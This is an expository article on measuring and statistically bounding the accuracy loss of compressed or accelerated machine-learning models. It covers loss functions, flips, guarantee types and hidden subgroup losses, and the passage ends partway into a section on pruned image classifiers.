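# Statistical guarantees on accuracy loss in compressed and accelerated models

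## How models are made cheaper to run, and how the result is usually checked

Running a large machine-learning model uses memory, time and electricity on every request, so operators often serve a version that uses less. This version may, for example, store its numbers in fewer bits or stop computing early, and its answers will sometimes differ from the original model's. A statistical guarantee puts an upper limit on the resulting loss of accuracy, based on a finite sample of inputs and stated assumptions.

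Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open-weight language model from Meta, has 70 billion weights, the numbers that training adjusts, each normally stored in 16 bits. Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2024), in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, rounded the weights to 4 bits and ran the original and rounded models on seven standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. The average score fell from 84.40 to 84.00. An operator who gets that result on a validation set (labelled examples kept back from training) switches to the rounded model, because it is about a quarter of the size and scores less than half a point lower.

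Organisations that run models in production decide in much the same way. In *Quantized Inference for OneRec-V2*, Su, Luo and colleagues (2026) moved the heaviest arithmetic of a recommendation model at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, from 16 bits to 8 and rebuilt the serving software around it. Together, these changes cut the average response time from 139 to 70 milliseconds. The team then compared average user behaviour for a week. Watch time rose by 0.044% in the main app and fell by 0.157% in the Lite app, where six of the eight metrics fell, all by less than 0.5%. The team concluded that recommendations had not suffered. The Wikimedia Foundation runs a classifier that flags sentences in need of a citation, and Baigutanova, Trokhymovych and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Reference Need Assessment System for Wikipedia*, deployed it in 8 bits. The time per sentence halved and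 accuracy fell from 69.2% to 67.6%, which they judged comparable. The 8-bit classifier also finds more of the sentences that need a citation (74.3% against 69.1%) and raises more false alarms, but the accuracy figure does not show this change.

### Four ways to spend less

Quantization stores numbers in fewer bits. The simplest scheme divides the range between the smallest and largest weights in a group into 2^b − 1 equal steps, where b is the number of bits, and rounds each weight to the nearest step. If the weights run from −0.6 to 0.9 and b is 4, there are 15 steps of 0.1, and a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2. An operator adjusts the number of bits to trade running cost against quality. This adjustable quantity is called the setting and is written λ below for every technique. One very large value widens the steps for its whole group, so engineers keep the groups small. *Pushing Intelligence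 to 4-bit* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA's 4-bit format, which has only fifteen distinct values but gives every block of 16 numbers its own scale. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 85 on the exam MMLU-Pro in 8 bits and 84 in this format. *QUASAR* (2026) reports that rounding a finished model is becoming more brittle on newer reasoning models, because small errors can accumulate over long contexts. Some developers avoid the problem by training in 4 bits from the start, as DeepSeek did with much of DeepSeek-V4. The 4-bit model is then the original, so there is no compression loss unless someone compresses it further.

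Pruning deletes parameters, and the user chooses what fraction to remove. *Compress and Compare* (Boggust, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2024) describes the simplest version, which sets the weights with the smallest absolute values to zero. Structured versions remove whole neurons, layers or experts, an expert being one of many parallel sub-networks of which the model uses a few at a time. In *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts* (2026), the pruned model keeps 64 of the 256 experts in each layer. A pruned model is smaller but not always faster, so its speed has to be measured. In *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction* (2025), pruning 40% of a 7-billion-parameter model lowered its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, from 93.6% to 91.2% and raised the time it took to complete them from 23.3 to 29.1 minutes. *Large Models for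 Small Devices* (2026) reports that every structurally pruned model in its comparison ran slower than its original on ordinary processors, partly because the pruned models wrote longer answers.

Early exit stops the computation once an answer looks good enough. A neural network passes its input through a stack of layers, and an early-exit network can produce an answer at several of them. Jazbec, Timans and colleagues (2024) describe the usual rule in *Fast yet Safe*. Each of these layers produces an answer and a confidence score between 0 and 1, often the probability of the top answer, and the computation ends at the first layer where the score reaches a threshold λ. An input that never reaches the threshold goes through the full network. Lowering the threshold saves more computation but generally reduces accuracy. The rule uses confidence as a stand-in for correctness, but a network can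 be confident in a wrong answer.

The same idea applies to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The operator pays for every token (a word or piece of a word). Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, asked the open model Qwen3-32B for Allen's age in ten years, given that Darrell's and Allen's ages are in the ratio 7:11 and add up to 162. The right answer is 109, and the model reasoned for 1,060 tokens. When they asked for a provisional answer after 0 or 128 tokens, they got 99, which is Allen's age today. They got 112 after 256 tokens, 119 after 384, and 109 from 512 onwards. Stopping at 512 would have saved about half the tokens and still given the right answer, but stopping at any of the earlier points would have given a wrong one.

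Here the setting may be a token budget, the same for every question, or a threshold on some signal such as confidence. Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformal Thinking* that a threshold can be harder to choose than a budget, because its value often has no obvious meaning and varies widely between signals. They add a second threshold for giving up on questions the model seems unlikely to solve.

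Token dropping shortens the input. Models that accept images turn each one into many tokens, which make up most of the input. A selection rule scores these tokens, for instance by how much attention the model gives them. In the notation of *Fast-Slow Efficient Training for Multimodal Large Language Models via Visual Token Pruning* (2026), the rule keeps k = (1 − p)n of the n tokens, where p is the adjustable pruning ratio. *S²Prune* (2026) cuts LLaVA-OneVision-7B's 729 image tokens to 160, and the model keeps 94.6% of its average score on four benchmarks. With 80 tokens, it keeps 86.8%. *An AI4AI Framework for Visual Token Pruning* (2026) reports keeping more than 99% of performance after removing 94.4% of the tokens, on other models and benchmarks. *When Token Pruning is Worse than Random* (2025) finds that in the deeper layers of the models it examines, existing selection rules did about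 as well as discarding tokens at random, or worse.

Quantization and pruning change the model once, for every input. Early exit and token dropping leave the weights alone and decide what to compute for each input. With a confidence threshold, an input that never reaches it gets exactly the original model's answer, so any accuracy loss comes from the inputs that exited early, whereas quantization can affect the answer to any input. Per-input settings also take much less compute to test. Dong and colleagues recorded each model's provisional answers and used the records to work out what each of 101 thresholds would have done, whereas testing a new bit width or pruning ratio means building another model and running it. Some methods don't fit this division. *POP* (2026) chooses which parts of the network to prune for each context, and a flat token budget cuts every chain of reasoning at the same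 length. The techniques can also be combined, as in an early-exit network with quantized weights.

### What the usual check measures

Whatever the technique, the usual check is to run the original and modified models on a labelled sample and compare their average scores, as in the Llama example. MLCommons, the industry consortium behind the MLPerf benchmarks, requires entries in the main ("closed") division of its DeepSeek-R1 benchmark to reach 99% of the accuracy of an 8-bit reference model.

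Comparing a model's scores before and after compression catches large failures without a statistical test. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-70B scored 95.3% at 16 bits, 92.1% at 4 bits and 65.1% at 8 bits. The 8-bit version did worse than the 4-bit version because the damage depends on the rounding scheme as well as the number of bits.

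Small drops in accuracy are harder to interpret. Across the five models in *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026), the largest drop was 3.1 points and all the confidence intervals overlapped, so a standard checklist would have flagged none of them. This is weak reassurance, because the margin of error can be wider than the drop most operators are looking for. It is about 3.5 points either way on a test of 400 items at 85% accuracy, as *Offline AI Modules* (2026) reports for its own benchmark. That paper therefore also uses an exact McNemar test, which is a better tool. The test uses only the items that one version gets right and the other gets wrong, and checks whether the split is more lopsided than coin flips would produce. Even so, failing to find a difference does not show that the difference is small, so an operator who wants to know that the loss stays under some limit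 has to test for that.

Doing so takes some vocabulary. A loss function gives each input a number for how badly the cheaper version did on it. A simple one assigns 1 to a lost answer, which the original model gets right and the cheaper version does not, and 0 to everything else. (Plain accuracy blurs this, since answers that change from wrong to right can cancel the losses, as *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) explains.) The risk is the expected loss over the inputs that the model will meet:

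R(λ) = E[ℓ(λ, X)],

where X is a future input and ℓ(λ, X) is the loss on it at setting λ. With the lost-answer loss, the risk is the share of all inputs whose answers get lost. Nobody can observe it, because most of those inputs have not arrived yet. What an operator can compute is the sample average, the mean loss on n inputs already in hand.

The loss rate measured on a sample can differ from the true rate by chance. Suppose a setting really loses 6% of answers and the operator will accept at most 5%. On a sample of 100 inputs, the operator will count five or fewer losses, and approve the setting, about 44% of the time.

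The calibration set is the set of inputs an operator uses to choose and certify a setting. It must be separate from any data used to produce the compressed or accelerated model, because a model tends to score better on examples that were used to make it. Engineers also use the term "calibration data" for the sample text that many quantizers use to tune their rounding, and that text cannot be reused in the calibration set.

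A calibration set is informative about future inputs only if the two are statistically alike. The usual assumption is that all inputs, past and future, are drawn independently from the same source. For models that choose their words partly at random, Dong and colleagues also require the random choices to be independent from one question to the next. Some results need only exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration and future inputs together would not change their joint distribution. Cards dealt from a well-shuffled deck are exchangeable but not independent, because each card dealt changes what remains. Calibration questions collected in January are not exchangeable with June's traffic if a new product has brought in different users in between.

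### Two readings of a guarantee

The operator fixes a target α, say 5%, and uses the calibration set to pick a setting. A different calibration set might have led to a different setting, so the risk of the chosen one, R(λ̂), varies from draw to draw. Jazbec and colleagues distinguish two ways of limiting it. A guarantee in expectation requires that

E[R(λ̂)] ≤ α,

with the average running over all the calibration sets that the operator might have drawn. A high-probability guarantee requires that

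P(R(λ̂) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ,

so that the risk meets the target on all but a fraction δ of draws. The operator chooses δ as well; 0.05 and 0.1 are common values, for a confidence of 95% or 90%.

Suppose 100 operators, each with their own calibration set, have a target risk of 5%. If 80 end up with a setting whose risk is 3% and 20 with one whose risk is 12%, the average is 4.8%, so the condition in expectation holds even though 20 operators miss the target. A high-probability guarantee with δ = 0.05 rules this out, because no more than about five in a hundred may miss the target. It doesn't limit how far those five exceed it, however. If 95 operators had a risk of 4% and five had 30%, the high-probability condition would hold, but the average would be 5.3%, above the target. Neither condition therefore implies the other, although Jazbec and colleagues call the high-probability one stronger, and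 it does lead to more cautious settings in practice. An operator who calibrates once and serves the result for a year probably wants the high-probability guarantee, while a company that recalibrates hundreds of workloads may reasonably care about the average.

### Four meanings of "worst case"

Both readings are about the risk, and the risk is an average over inputs. Someone who asks about the worst case may have something else in mind. Suppose a service receives 1,000 questions, 100 of them in Finnish, and the cheaper version loses 20 answers, all in Finnish. The average loss is 2%. "Worst case" could then refer to any of these:

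- The worst calibration draw. An unlucky sample can make a bad setting look good. A high-probability guarantee limits how often that happens, but what it protects is still the average.
- The worst-off fraction of inputs. Rank the questions by loss and take the worst 5%. Of those 50 questions the service lost 20, a mean loss of 40%. A tail guarantee bounds a figure of this kind, without identifying the questions behind it.
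- The worst group. Finnish speakers lost 20% of their answers and everyone else lost none. A group guarantee holds separately within each of several groups, which someone has to name in advance. The pattern is realistic: Boggust and colleagues cite earlier work in which pruning barely moved the overall accuracy of image classifiers but hurt rare subgroups disproportionately.
- The worst single input. For each of the 20 people who got a wrong answer, the loss was total. A bound at this level would have to cover every possible question, including those that no sample contains.

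These need different guarantees. Even if a method kept the average loss at 2% on every possible calibration draw, the service could still lose one Finnish answer in five. Jazbec and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own method, which controls the expected loss across all inputs together. They leave control of the tails, and control within narrower classes of input, to future work.

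## What counts as accuracy loss

A guarantee limits the average or the tail of some loss function, and the operator has to choose that function first. The choice can decide whether a cheaper version passes. Suppose an operator gives 1,000 multiple-choice questions to the original model and to the cheaper version, and counts the results:

| Original model | Cheaper version | Questions |
|---|---|---|
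| Right | Right | 740 |
| Right | Wrong (lost answer) | 60 |
| Wrong | Right (gained answer) | 55 |
| Wrong | Wrong, same answer | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong, different answer | 35 |

The original model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and the compressed model answers 795, so accuracy drops by half a percentage point. However, 6% of the answers changed from right to wrong, and 15% changed in total. An operator with a 5% limit would approve the compressed model based on the accuracy drop but reject it based on either of the other two figures.

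### Lost, gained and changed answers

Simple arithmetic links these figures. Let B be the share of questions that both models get right, L the share of lost answers and G the share of gained answers. The original's accuracy is B + L and the cheaper version's is B + G, so

accuracy drop = (B + L) − (B + G) = L − G.

G cannot be negative, so the drop is at most L. An answer also has to change to go from right to wrong, so L is at most C, the share of changed answers:

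L − G ≤ L ≤ C.

In the example, this reads 0.5% ≤ 6% ≤ 15%. (The last step assumes that the same answer always gets the same mark, which an inconsistent grader can violate.)

A limit on changed answers therefore also limits lost answers, and a limit on lost answers limits the accuracy drop. The reverse doesn't hold. In *The Illusion of Equivalency*, Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) proved that when both models have accuracy a, the share of questions they both get right can lie anywhere between max(0, 2a − 1) and a. If both score 60%, the compressed or accelerated model may have lost correct answers on anywhere from 0% to 40% of the questions. For the scores of 80% and 79.5% in the example, L could be from 0.5% to 20.5%. The paper also makes a mistake that is easy to repeat. It treats a both-right share of 68.2% as meaning that 31.8% of the decisions flipped, but that 31.8% includes questions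 both models get wrong. In the example, B is 74%, which leaves 26%, but only 11.5% of the answers moved between right and wrong.

*Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) gives these counts for 67 tasks in Polish that require a model to use software tools. Going from 8 bits to 4, an 11-billion-parameter model lost 19 tasks and gained 1. A 7-billion-parameter model lost 4 and gained 8, so its score went up, although four tasks that used to work had stopped working. (With so few tasks, chance could easily produce a 4–8 split.)

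*Accuracy is Not All You Need*, a paper from Microsoft Research, introduced the word "flips" for answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right when a language model is compressed. Xu and colleagues had proposed a related measure, label loyalty, for compressed versions of the older model BERT in 2021. When the Microsoft team rounded Llama2-70b-chat to 4 bits, its accuracy on MMLU, an exam with four options per question, dropped by 0.78 points, while 5.65% of its answers flipped. If L is the share of answers that went from right to wrong and G is the share that went from wrong to right, then L + G is 5.65% and L − G is 0.78%, so L is about 3.2% and G is about 2.4%. Another 2.4% of answers changed from one wrong option to another.

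Rounding errors correct almost as many answers as they make wrong. The team attributes this to the margin, the gap between the probabilities of the model's best and second-best options. The margin averaged 0.76 on questions the model got right and 0.43 on those it got wrong, so a small disturbance changes a wrong answer more easily. The 4-bit version changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones. About half of the changed wrong answers became right, more than the one in three expected by chance, because the three remaining options are not equally likely.

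Flips that cancel still add noise to the comparison, so a drop of a given size is harder to detect when more answers flip. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the true accuracy drop is zero, the standard error of the measured drop on n questions is √((L + G)/n). That is 1.1 points in the example, so the operator cannot tell the half-point drop from no drop.

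### Whether gains should count

A net loss function is +1 for a lost answer, −1 for a gained answer and 0 otherwise, so its average is the accuracy drop. The one-sided lost-answer loss introduced earlier does not subtract gained answers, so its average is L.

The treatment of negative losses matters when an operator uses a calibration set to choose a setting. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) addresses this issue in a slightly different problem. Misleading material in a prompt can make a model's answer worse, so the paper's baseline is the same model with that material removed. When the material helps, the loss is negative. Earlier work replaced all negative losses with zero because the standard method needs losses between 0 and 1. Wynn and colleagues object that the method then cannot distinguish a setting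 that beats the baseline from one that equals it, so it picks needlessly cautious settings.

Their remedy is to rescale the loss. If it lies between a and b, they replace the loss ℓ and the target α with

ℓ′ = (ℓ − a)/(b − a) and α′ = (α − a)/(b − a).

Rescaling a loss ℓ between −1 and 1 to ℓ′ = (ℓ + 1)/2 changes a target of 0.05 to 0.525. Keeping the average of ℓ′ below 0.525 is the same as keeping the average of ℓ below 0.05, so negative losses still offset positive ones. Across nine tasks, this rescaling met the same targets as setting negative losses to zero and saved much more computation.

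This is a good argument for an operator who cares about the total. A company that sorts a million scanned invoices and pays someone to fix the mistakes pays the same for a given number of mistakes, whichever invoices they are in, so it should use the net loss. The argument is weaker when a gain to one person does not make up for a loss to another. If a tool that checks prescriptions stops catching one patient's dangerous drug combination, that patient is not helped when it starts catching someone else's. The one-sided loss also suits an operator whose customers have built procedures around answers that the original model gets right.

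However, the one-sided loss can be too strict. A compressed or accelerated model that lost 6% of the answers and gained 20% would exceed a 5% limit, even though it would be 14 points more accurate and most operators would want to deploy it. One compromise is to count each gained answer as a loss of −w, with w between 0 and 1. With w = 0.5, a model that lost 6% of the answers and gained 5.5% would have an average loss of 6% − 2.75% = 3.25%. The right w depends on how much harm a lost answer does compared with the benefit of a gained one, which statistics can't determine.

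### Doing without labels

To count changed answers, an operator only has to run both models and compare. Nobody needs to know the right answer. Jazbec and colleagues define two risks for early exit that differ in just this respect. Write ŷ(λ) for the answer at setting λ, ŷ for the full model's answer, Y for the right answer and ℓ for any loss that compares two answers. Then

performance gap risk = E[ℓ(ŷ(λ), Y) − ℓ(ŷ, Y)],

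consistency risk = E[ℓ(ŷ(λ), ŷ)].

The performance gap risk measures the net loss in accuracy, L − G, and needs labeled data. The consistency risk, C, uses the full model's answer as the label, so recent traffic can serve as the calibration set, and there is usually far more traffic than anyone could afford to label. Since L − G ≤ C, showing that at most 5% of answers change also shows that accuracy drops by at most 5 percentage points.

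Counting every changed answer as a loss treats the original's mistakes as correct. In the example, the operator would count 150 losses, but only 60 of those changes replace a right answer with a wrong one. Another 55 are corrections, and 35 replace one wrong answer with another. The problem gets worse as the original gets weaker, because more of the changes start from a wrong answer. *One Model, Two Precisions* (Khan and Allan Kevin T, 2026) reports tests of the small model Qwen3-0.6B on 8,398 multiple-choice questions. Rounding the model to 8 bits changed 5.0% of its answers and moved its accuracy from 49.6% to 49.5%. A 6-bit copy gave different answers from the 8-bit copy on 15.8% of the questions and scored 49.8%. A 5% limit on changed answers would rule out moving from the 8-bit copy to the 6-bit one, although the 6-bit copy is no less accurate.

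Free text is harder to compare because two correct answers can use different words, and a word-for-word comparison counts that as a change. The Microsoft team left wrong-to-wrong changes out of its flips partly for this reason, since long outputs rarely match exactly. An operator can compare only the final answers, if there are any, or ask a person or another model whether two texts mean the same thing. Asking brings back some of the work that the operator avoided by not needing labels.

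### Graded quality

Many outputs are only partly right. In one test, the Microsoft team asked Llama-2-70b-chat to restrict a list of books to those published after 1980. The 16-bit original did so correctly, but the 4-bit version kept books from 1954 and left out one from 1997. A graded loss handles such cases by scoring each output and subtracting the compressed or accelerated version's score from the original's.

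The books question comes from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions. The team had GPT-4 score the answers out of ten. Rounding the 70-billion-parameter model to 4 bits lowered its average from 7.43 to 7.02, a larger relative loss than the 0.78 points on MMLU. This evidence is fairly thin, though, because a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 6.52 to 6.86 under one 8-bit scheme, and the team attributes small gains of this kind to noise in GPT-4's scoring.

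Noisy scores inflate a one-sided graded loss. Suppose two models are equally good, but the grader's noise makes the difference in their scores +1 half the time and −1 the other half. The net loss averages zero, but the one-sided loss averages 0.5 because it sets the negative differences to zero. Converting the scores into wins and losses is a poor solution because it discards the size of each difference. Kübler and colleagues recommend testing the scores themselves.

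A classifier's probabilities can also get worse while its answers stay the same. Jazbec and colleagues measure this with the Brier loss,

Σₖ (pₖ − 1[y = k])²,

where pₖ is the probability the model gives to option k, and 1[y = k] is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. If the original gives 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to three options and the first is right, its loss is 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.14. If the cheaper version gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, its loss is 0.38. Both models choose the first option, so anyone counting changed answers would miss the difference. It matters if the operator uses the probabilities to decide which cases a person should check.

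### Distances between output distributions

Language models produce a probability for every possible next token, and engineers often compare these probabilities directly. That requires no labels and no finished answers. The two models read the same text, and at each position the engineer compares the original's distribution p with the cheaper version's distribution q. Two common measures are

total variation = ½ Σᵥ |p(v) − q(v)|,

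KL divergence = Σᵥ p(v) log(p(v)/q(v)),

where v runs over the possible tokens. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of tokens.

The two measures can disagree. Suppose the original model gives two candidate tokens probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, and the modified version gives them 0.45 and 0.55. The total variation is 0.10, the KL divergence is 0.020, and the most probable token changes. Now suppose the original gives 0.95 and 0.05, and the modified version gives 0.85 and 0.15. The total variation is again 0.10 and the KL divergence is higher, at 0.051, but the most probable token stays the same.

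Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared these measures with the share of positions at which the most probable token changed, using 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 open models. Felicio calls these changes "flips" too, but "changed tokens" is clearer because a changed token need not make a right answer wrong. The share of changed tokens was close to the total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05 and 95% of copies between 0.89 and 1.29. A total variation of 0.04 would suggest that about 4% of tokens change.

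KL divergence was harder to interpret. A small disturbance shifts the gap between the two leading tokens in proportion to its size, but KL grows with the square of its size, so the rate of changed tokens grows roughly with the square root of KL. The multiplier varied fourfold between models and texts, mainly because KL is usually averaged over all tokens before the root is taken, and a few very large values can dominate that average. Felicio compared pairs of copies whose rates of changed tokens differed by at least 10%. When the pairs came from different models and texts, the copy with more changed tokens had the lower KL in 10.8% of cases and the lower total variation in 1.3%. For copies of one model tested on one text, the order by KL was wrong in only 0.2% of cases, so KL is good enough for ranking candidates within a single test.

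The ratio of 1.05 is an empirical finding, and it fell to 0.91 on computer code for one new model. Felicio proves a weaker result, that the top token can change only where the total variation is at least half the original model's margin at that position. The resulting upper bound on the rate of changed tokens was about six times the rate observed in a typical copy.

Nor do these distances show whether the changes do harm. Felicio gives a striking case: two pruned copies of Gemma-3-4B had the same KL divergence on a set of mathematics problems and nearly the same share of changed tokens, but one lost 33.3 points of accuracy and the other gained 4.8. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, studied this question across 28 quantized copies of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B. They split the change in score into a volume V, the number of lost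 and gained answers together, and a direction f, the fraction of those that are gains:

change in score = V(2f − 1)/N,

where N is the number of questions. In the earlier example, V is 115 and f is 55/115, which gives the familiar −0.5%.

Across all copies, higher KL divergence went with a lower average benchmark score, with rank correlations of −0.72 and −0.86 for the two models. Badly damaged copies produced most of that pattern. Among the copies close to the original, which operators actually choose between, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, neither reliably different from zero. KL divergence still tracked the volume of change in these copies (+0.94 and +0.55), but not reliably its direction. These groups contained only 17 and 16 copies, so a modest relationship could have gone unnoticed. Still, Nikolić and colleagues seem right to recommend using KL divergence to discard damaged copies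 and running real tasks to choose among the rest.

Perplexity, another common check, is based on the average log-probability that a model assigns to the tokens of a reference text. As with the accuracy drop, gains can cancel losses. When the Microsoft team added random noise to a model's log-probabilities, the perplexity stayed at 5.70, but the share of tokens the model would have predicted correctly fell from 61.3% to 21.5%.

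### The unit of loss

"At most 1% loss" means little until the operator says 1% of what. Suppose the cheaper version changes each token with probability p, independently of the others. An answer of T tokens then stays the same throughout with probability (1 − p)^T, so the chance of at least one change is

1 − (1 − p)^T.

With p = 0.1%, this is 1% for 10 tokens, 9.5% for 100 and 63% for 1,000. To keep 95% of 500-token answers unchanged, p would have to be about 0.01%.

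Independence is only an approximation. Felicio found that changed tokens tend to cluster, which lowers the share of answers affected. If the changes at p = 0.1% came in runs of ten, only about 10% of 1,000-token answers would contain any. Without assuming independence, an operator can say only that the chance of a T-token answer containing a changed token lies between p and Tp. One changed token also doesn't have to spoil an answer. As Nikolić and colleagues point out, many different programs can meet the same specification, whereas a small slip in a mathematical argument can carry through to the end.

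A model that labels every pixel of a street scene might get 1% of the pixels wrong by mislabeling the edges of objects or by missing a pedestrian completely. The average loss per pixel is the same in both cases. An operator who cares about pedestrians could instead define the loss per pedestrian, or count the images in which the model misses at least one.

For a chatbot, the sensible unit for measuring accuracy loss may be the whole conversation, because later replies depend on earlier ones. On MT-Bench, the 4-bit Llama-2-70b-chat scored 0.18 lower than the original on the first turn and 0.64 lower on the second. The unit also determines the sample size. A thousand ten-turn conversations are a thousand independent observations, and counting them as 10,000 would make the results look more certain than they are.

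### How much the original differs from itself

All these measures compare the compressed or accelerated model with the original, without accounting for variation in the original's own answers. The original often gives different answers to the same input, even when the operator sets it to always pick the most probable token. Computers round the result of each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the order of the additions can depend on the hardware, the software and the other requests in the same batch. These small differences can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally probable.

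Kübler and colleagues ran the same command twice to test Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on six benchmarks with 25,282 questions in total. The second run flipped 1.31% of the scores, about 330 questions, but accuracy moved by only 0.02 points. Changing the number or type of graphics processors, or the serving software, flipped 2.4% to 2.8% of scores. In theory, none of these changes should affect the answers.

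These flips set a minimum for the one-sided loss. About half of them are lost answers, so moving the unmodified model to another type of processor produced a one-sided loss of about 1.3%. An operator with a 1% limit on that loss would have had to reject the move. The net loss has no such minimum, because reruns gain about as many answers as they lose.

The same experiments cast doubt on flips as a sign of damage. One 8-bit version of the model flipped 8.71% of the scores, well above the floor, with no drop in accuracy. Another version, which kept the original weights but stored the model's working memory in 8 bits, flipped 9.03% and lost 0.79 points of accuracy, far more than chance would explain. Kübler and colleagues conclude that operators should test for an accuracy drop rather than set a limit on flips. They are right if the question is whether the model got worse. But the Microsoft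 team asks whether users can swap models without noticing, and for that purpose an 8.71% flip rate matters even when accuracy holds.

The noise floor is higher when whole texts are compared. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that repeating identical prompts at the most deterministic setting gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs for GPT-4o-mini and 9% for Llama-3.1-8B. Reasoning models write long outputs, and their accuracy can also vary more. Kübler and colleagues cite work by Yuan and colleagues that found deviations of up to 9% from changes that should have made no difference.

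Many services also sample tokens at random. If the original model answers a question correctly with probability r, then in two independent runs the first will be right and the second wrong with probability r(1 − r). For r = 0.8 that is 16%, even though the model hasn't changed. An operator can measure this effect by running the original twice on the calibration set and comparing the answers it loses between runs with those the compressed or accelerated version loses. On each input, the difference between the two losses lies between −1 and 1, so the operator can rescale it as Wynn and colleagues do and set a limit on the excess loss.

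## How a small average loss can hide a large one

An operator can choose a sensible loss function, measure a low average loss on the validation set, and still serve some users badly, for two separate reasons. One is dilution, where the sample contains the losses but the average spreads them over everyone. The other is scarcity, where the sample has too few affected inputs, if any, for the losses to show up. More data fixes scarcity but not dilution. Reporting results by group fixes dilution but makes scarcity worse, because each group has fewer inputs than the whole sample.

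### Dilution

Suppose a group makes up a share π of all inputs. Write ε for the average loss over everyone, ε_g for the average loss in the group and ε_r for the average loss in the rest. Then

ε = π·ε_g + (1 − π)·ε_r.

If the loss function is never negative, the last term is at least zero, so

ε_g ≤ ε/π.

A group reaches this limit when everyone else loses nothing. An average loss of 1% permits a loss of 2% in a group that makes up half the traffic, 10% in one that makes up a tenth, and 50% in one that makes up 2%. In a group that makes up 1% or less, the compressed or accelerated model could get every answer wrong. The Finnish speakers in the earlier example were at this limit.

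This limit would remain even without sampling error. An operator who knew that the risk was exactly 1% would still know only what the formula implies about the group of 2%.

Protecting a small group by tightening the target for everyone is rarely practical. To keep the loss below 5% in a group that makes up 2% of the total, the average loss would have to stay below 5% × 2% = 0.1%. Even the original model can exceed that limit when it runs on another type of processor.

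A net average loss doesn't limit how much a small group can lose, because gains elsewhere can offset the group's losses. If a compressed model's accuracy falls by 50 percentage points in a group that makes up 2% of the total, and rises by just over 1 point for everyone else, the average loss is zero. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, found gains and losses cancelling in this way in a test of gender stereotypes. The test measures how often a model prefers the sentence that links an occupation to the stereotypical pronoun. After one method rounded Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 3 bits, the preference for stereotypes rose by about 6 percentage points in sentences with male pronouns and fell by about 4 in sentences with female pronouns, so the overall score barely changed.

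### Scarcity

If a group makes up 1% of the traffic, a sample of 1,000 inputs will contain about ten from that group, usually between 4 and 16. If the compressed or accelerated model loses a fifth of that group's answers, a sample will contain two of those losses on average, but about 14% of samples will contain none.

Rarer failures are harder still to catch. A failure that affects a fraction q of inputs is absent from n independent inputs with probability

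(1 − q)ⁿ.

A sample of 1,000 inputs has about a 90% chance of missing a failure that affects one input in 10,000. The same failure will occur about 100 times in a million requests to the deployed service. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once before deployment, the operator would need to test about 30,000 inputs. Splitting the results by group doesn't help when the sample contains no inputs from the affected group.

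Splitting a test set into groups gives unreliable accuracy figures for groups with few members. Gee, Zugarini and Quadrianto (2024), in *Are Compressed Language Models Less Subgroup Robust?*, used a dataset of US Supreme Court opinions with 22 groups, defined by the topic of the case and the direction of the decision. Five of those groups have between three and six test cases, so one changed answer moves a group's accuracy by 17 to 33 percentage points. The number of inputs a group needs depends on the loss limit and the confidence the operator wants, but it is certainly more than six.

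The worst result among many small groups is also likely to be extreme partly by chance, because each group's figure is noisy. In the stereotype test, the largest shift Wu and colleagues report is a 53-point fall for sentences about secretaries, in a pruned model whose overall score fell by 2.2 points. The 95% confidence interval for the secretaries runs from a fall of 14 points to one of 78, and it does not adjust for this being the largest of many shifts.

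Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets usually hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. A model can therefore pass a test and still fail in use, even if the test queries perfectly resemble the real ones.

Their partial remedy is to replace a yes-or-no outcome with a graded one. They were interested in harmful outputs, such as instructions for making a dangerous chemical. For each query, they measured the probability p that the model produces the harmful output, which is often tiny but not zero. They then converted p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), for which theory suggests that the extreme tail follows a straight line:

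log(share of queries scoring above ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

Jones and colleagues fitted a and b to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set and extended the line. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. These forecasts are imprecise, but they are more informative than a count of zero failures in 900 queries. An operator could try the same method on a compressed or accelerated model by scoring how close each input comes to getting a different answer, although the study did not test compression.

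The extrapolation works only if the most extreme inputs in the sample resemble the most extreme ones in deployment. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) notes that it can fail when deployment contains a rare kind of input that the evaluation set lacks. For example, if no one in the sample wrote in Malayalam, the highest scores among the English questions are of little use for predicting what Malayalam speakers will get.

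### Which groups lose most

A group can lose at most ε/π. How much groups actually lose has to be measured, and much of the early evidence came from pruned image classifiers.

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 networks from scratch at each level of pruning to separate the effect of pruning from random variation between training runs. On ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 classes, removing 70% of the weights during training lowered average accuracy from 76.68% to 75.02%. For 372 classes, the change in accuracy differed from the average change by a statistically significant amount. Some of these classes did better than the average and some worse, but the falls were much larger than the rises.

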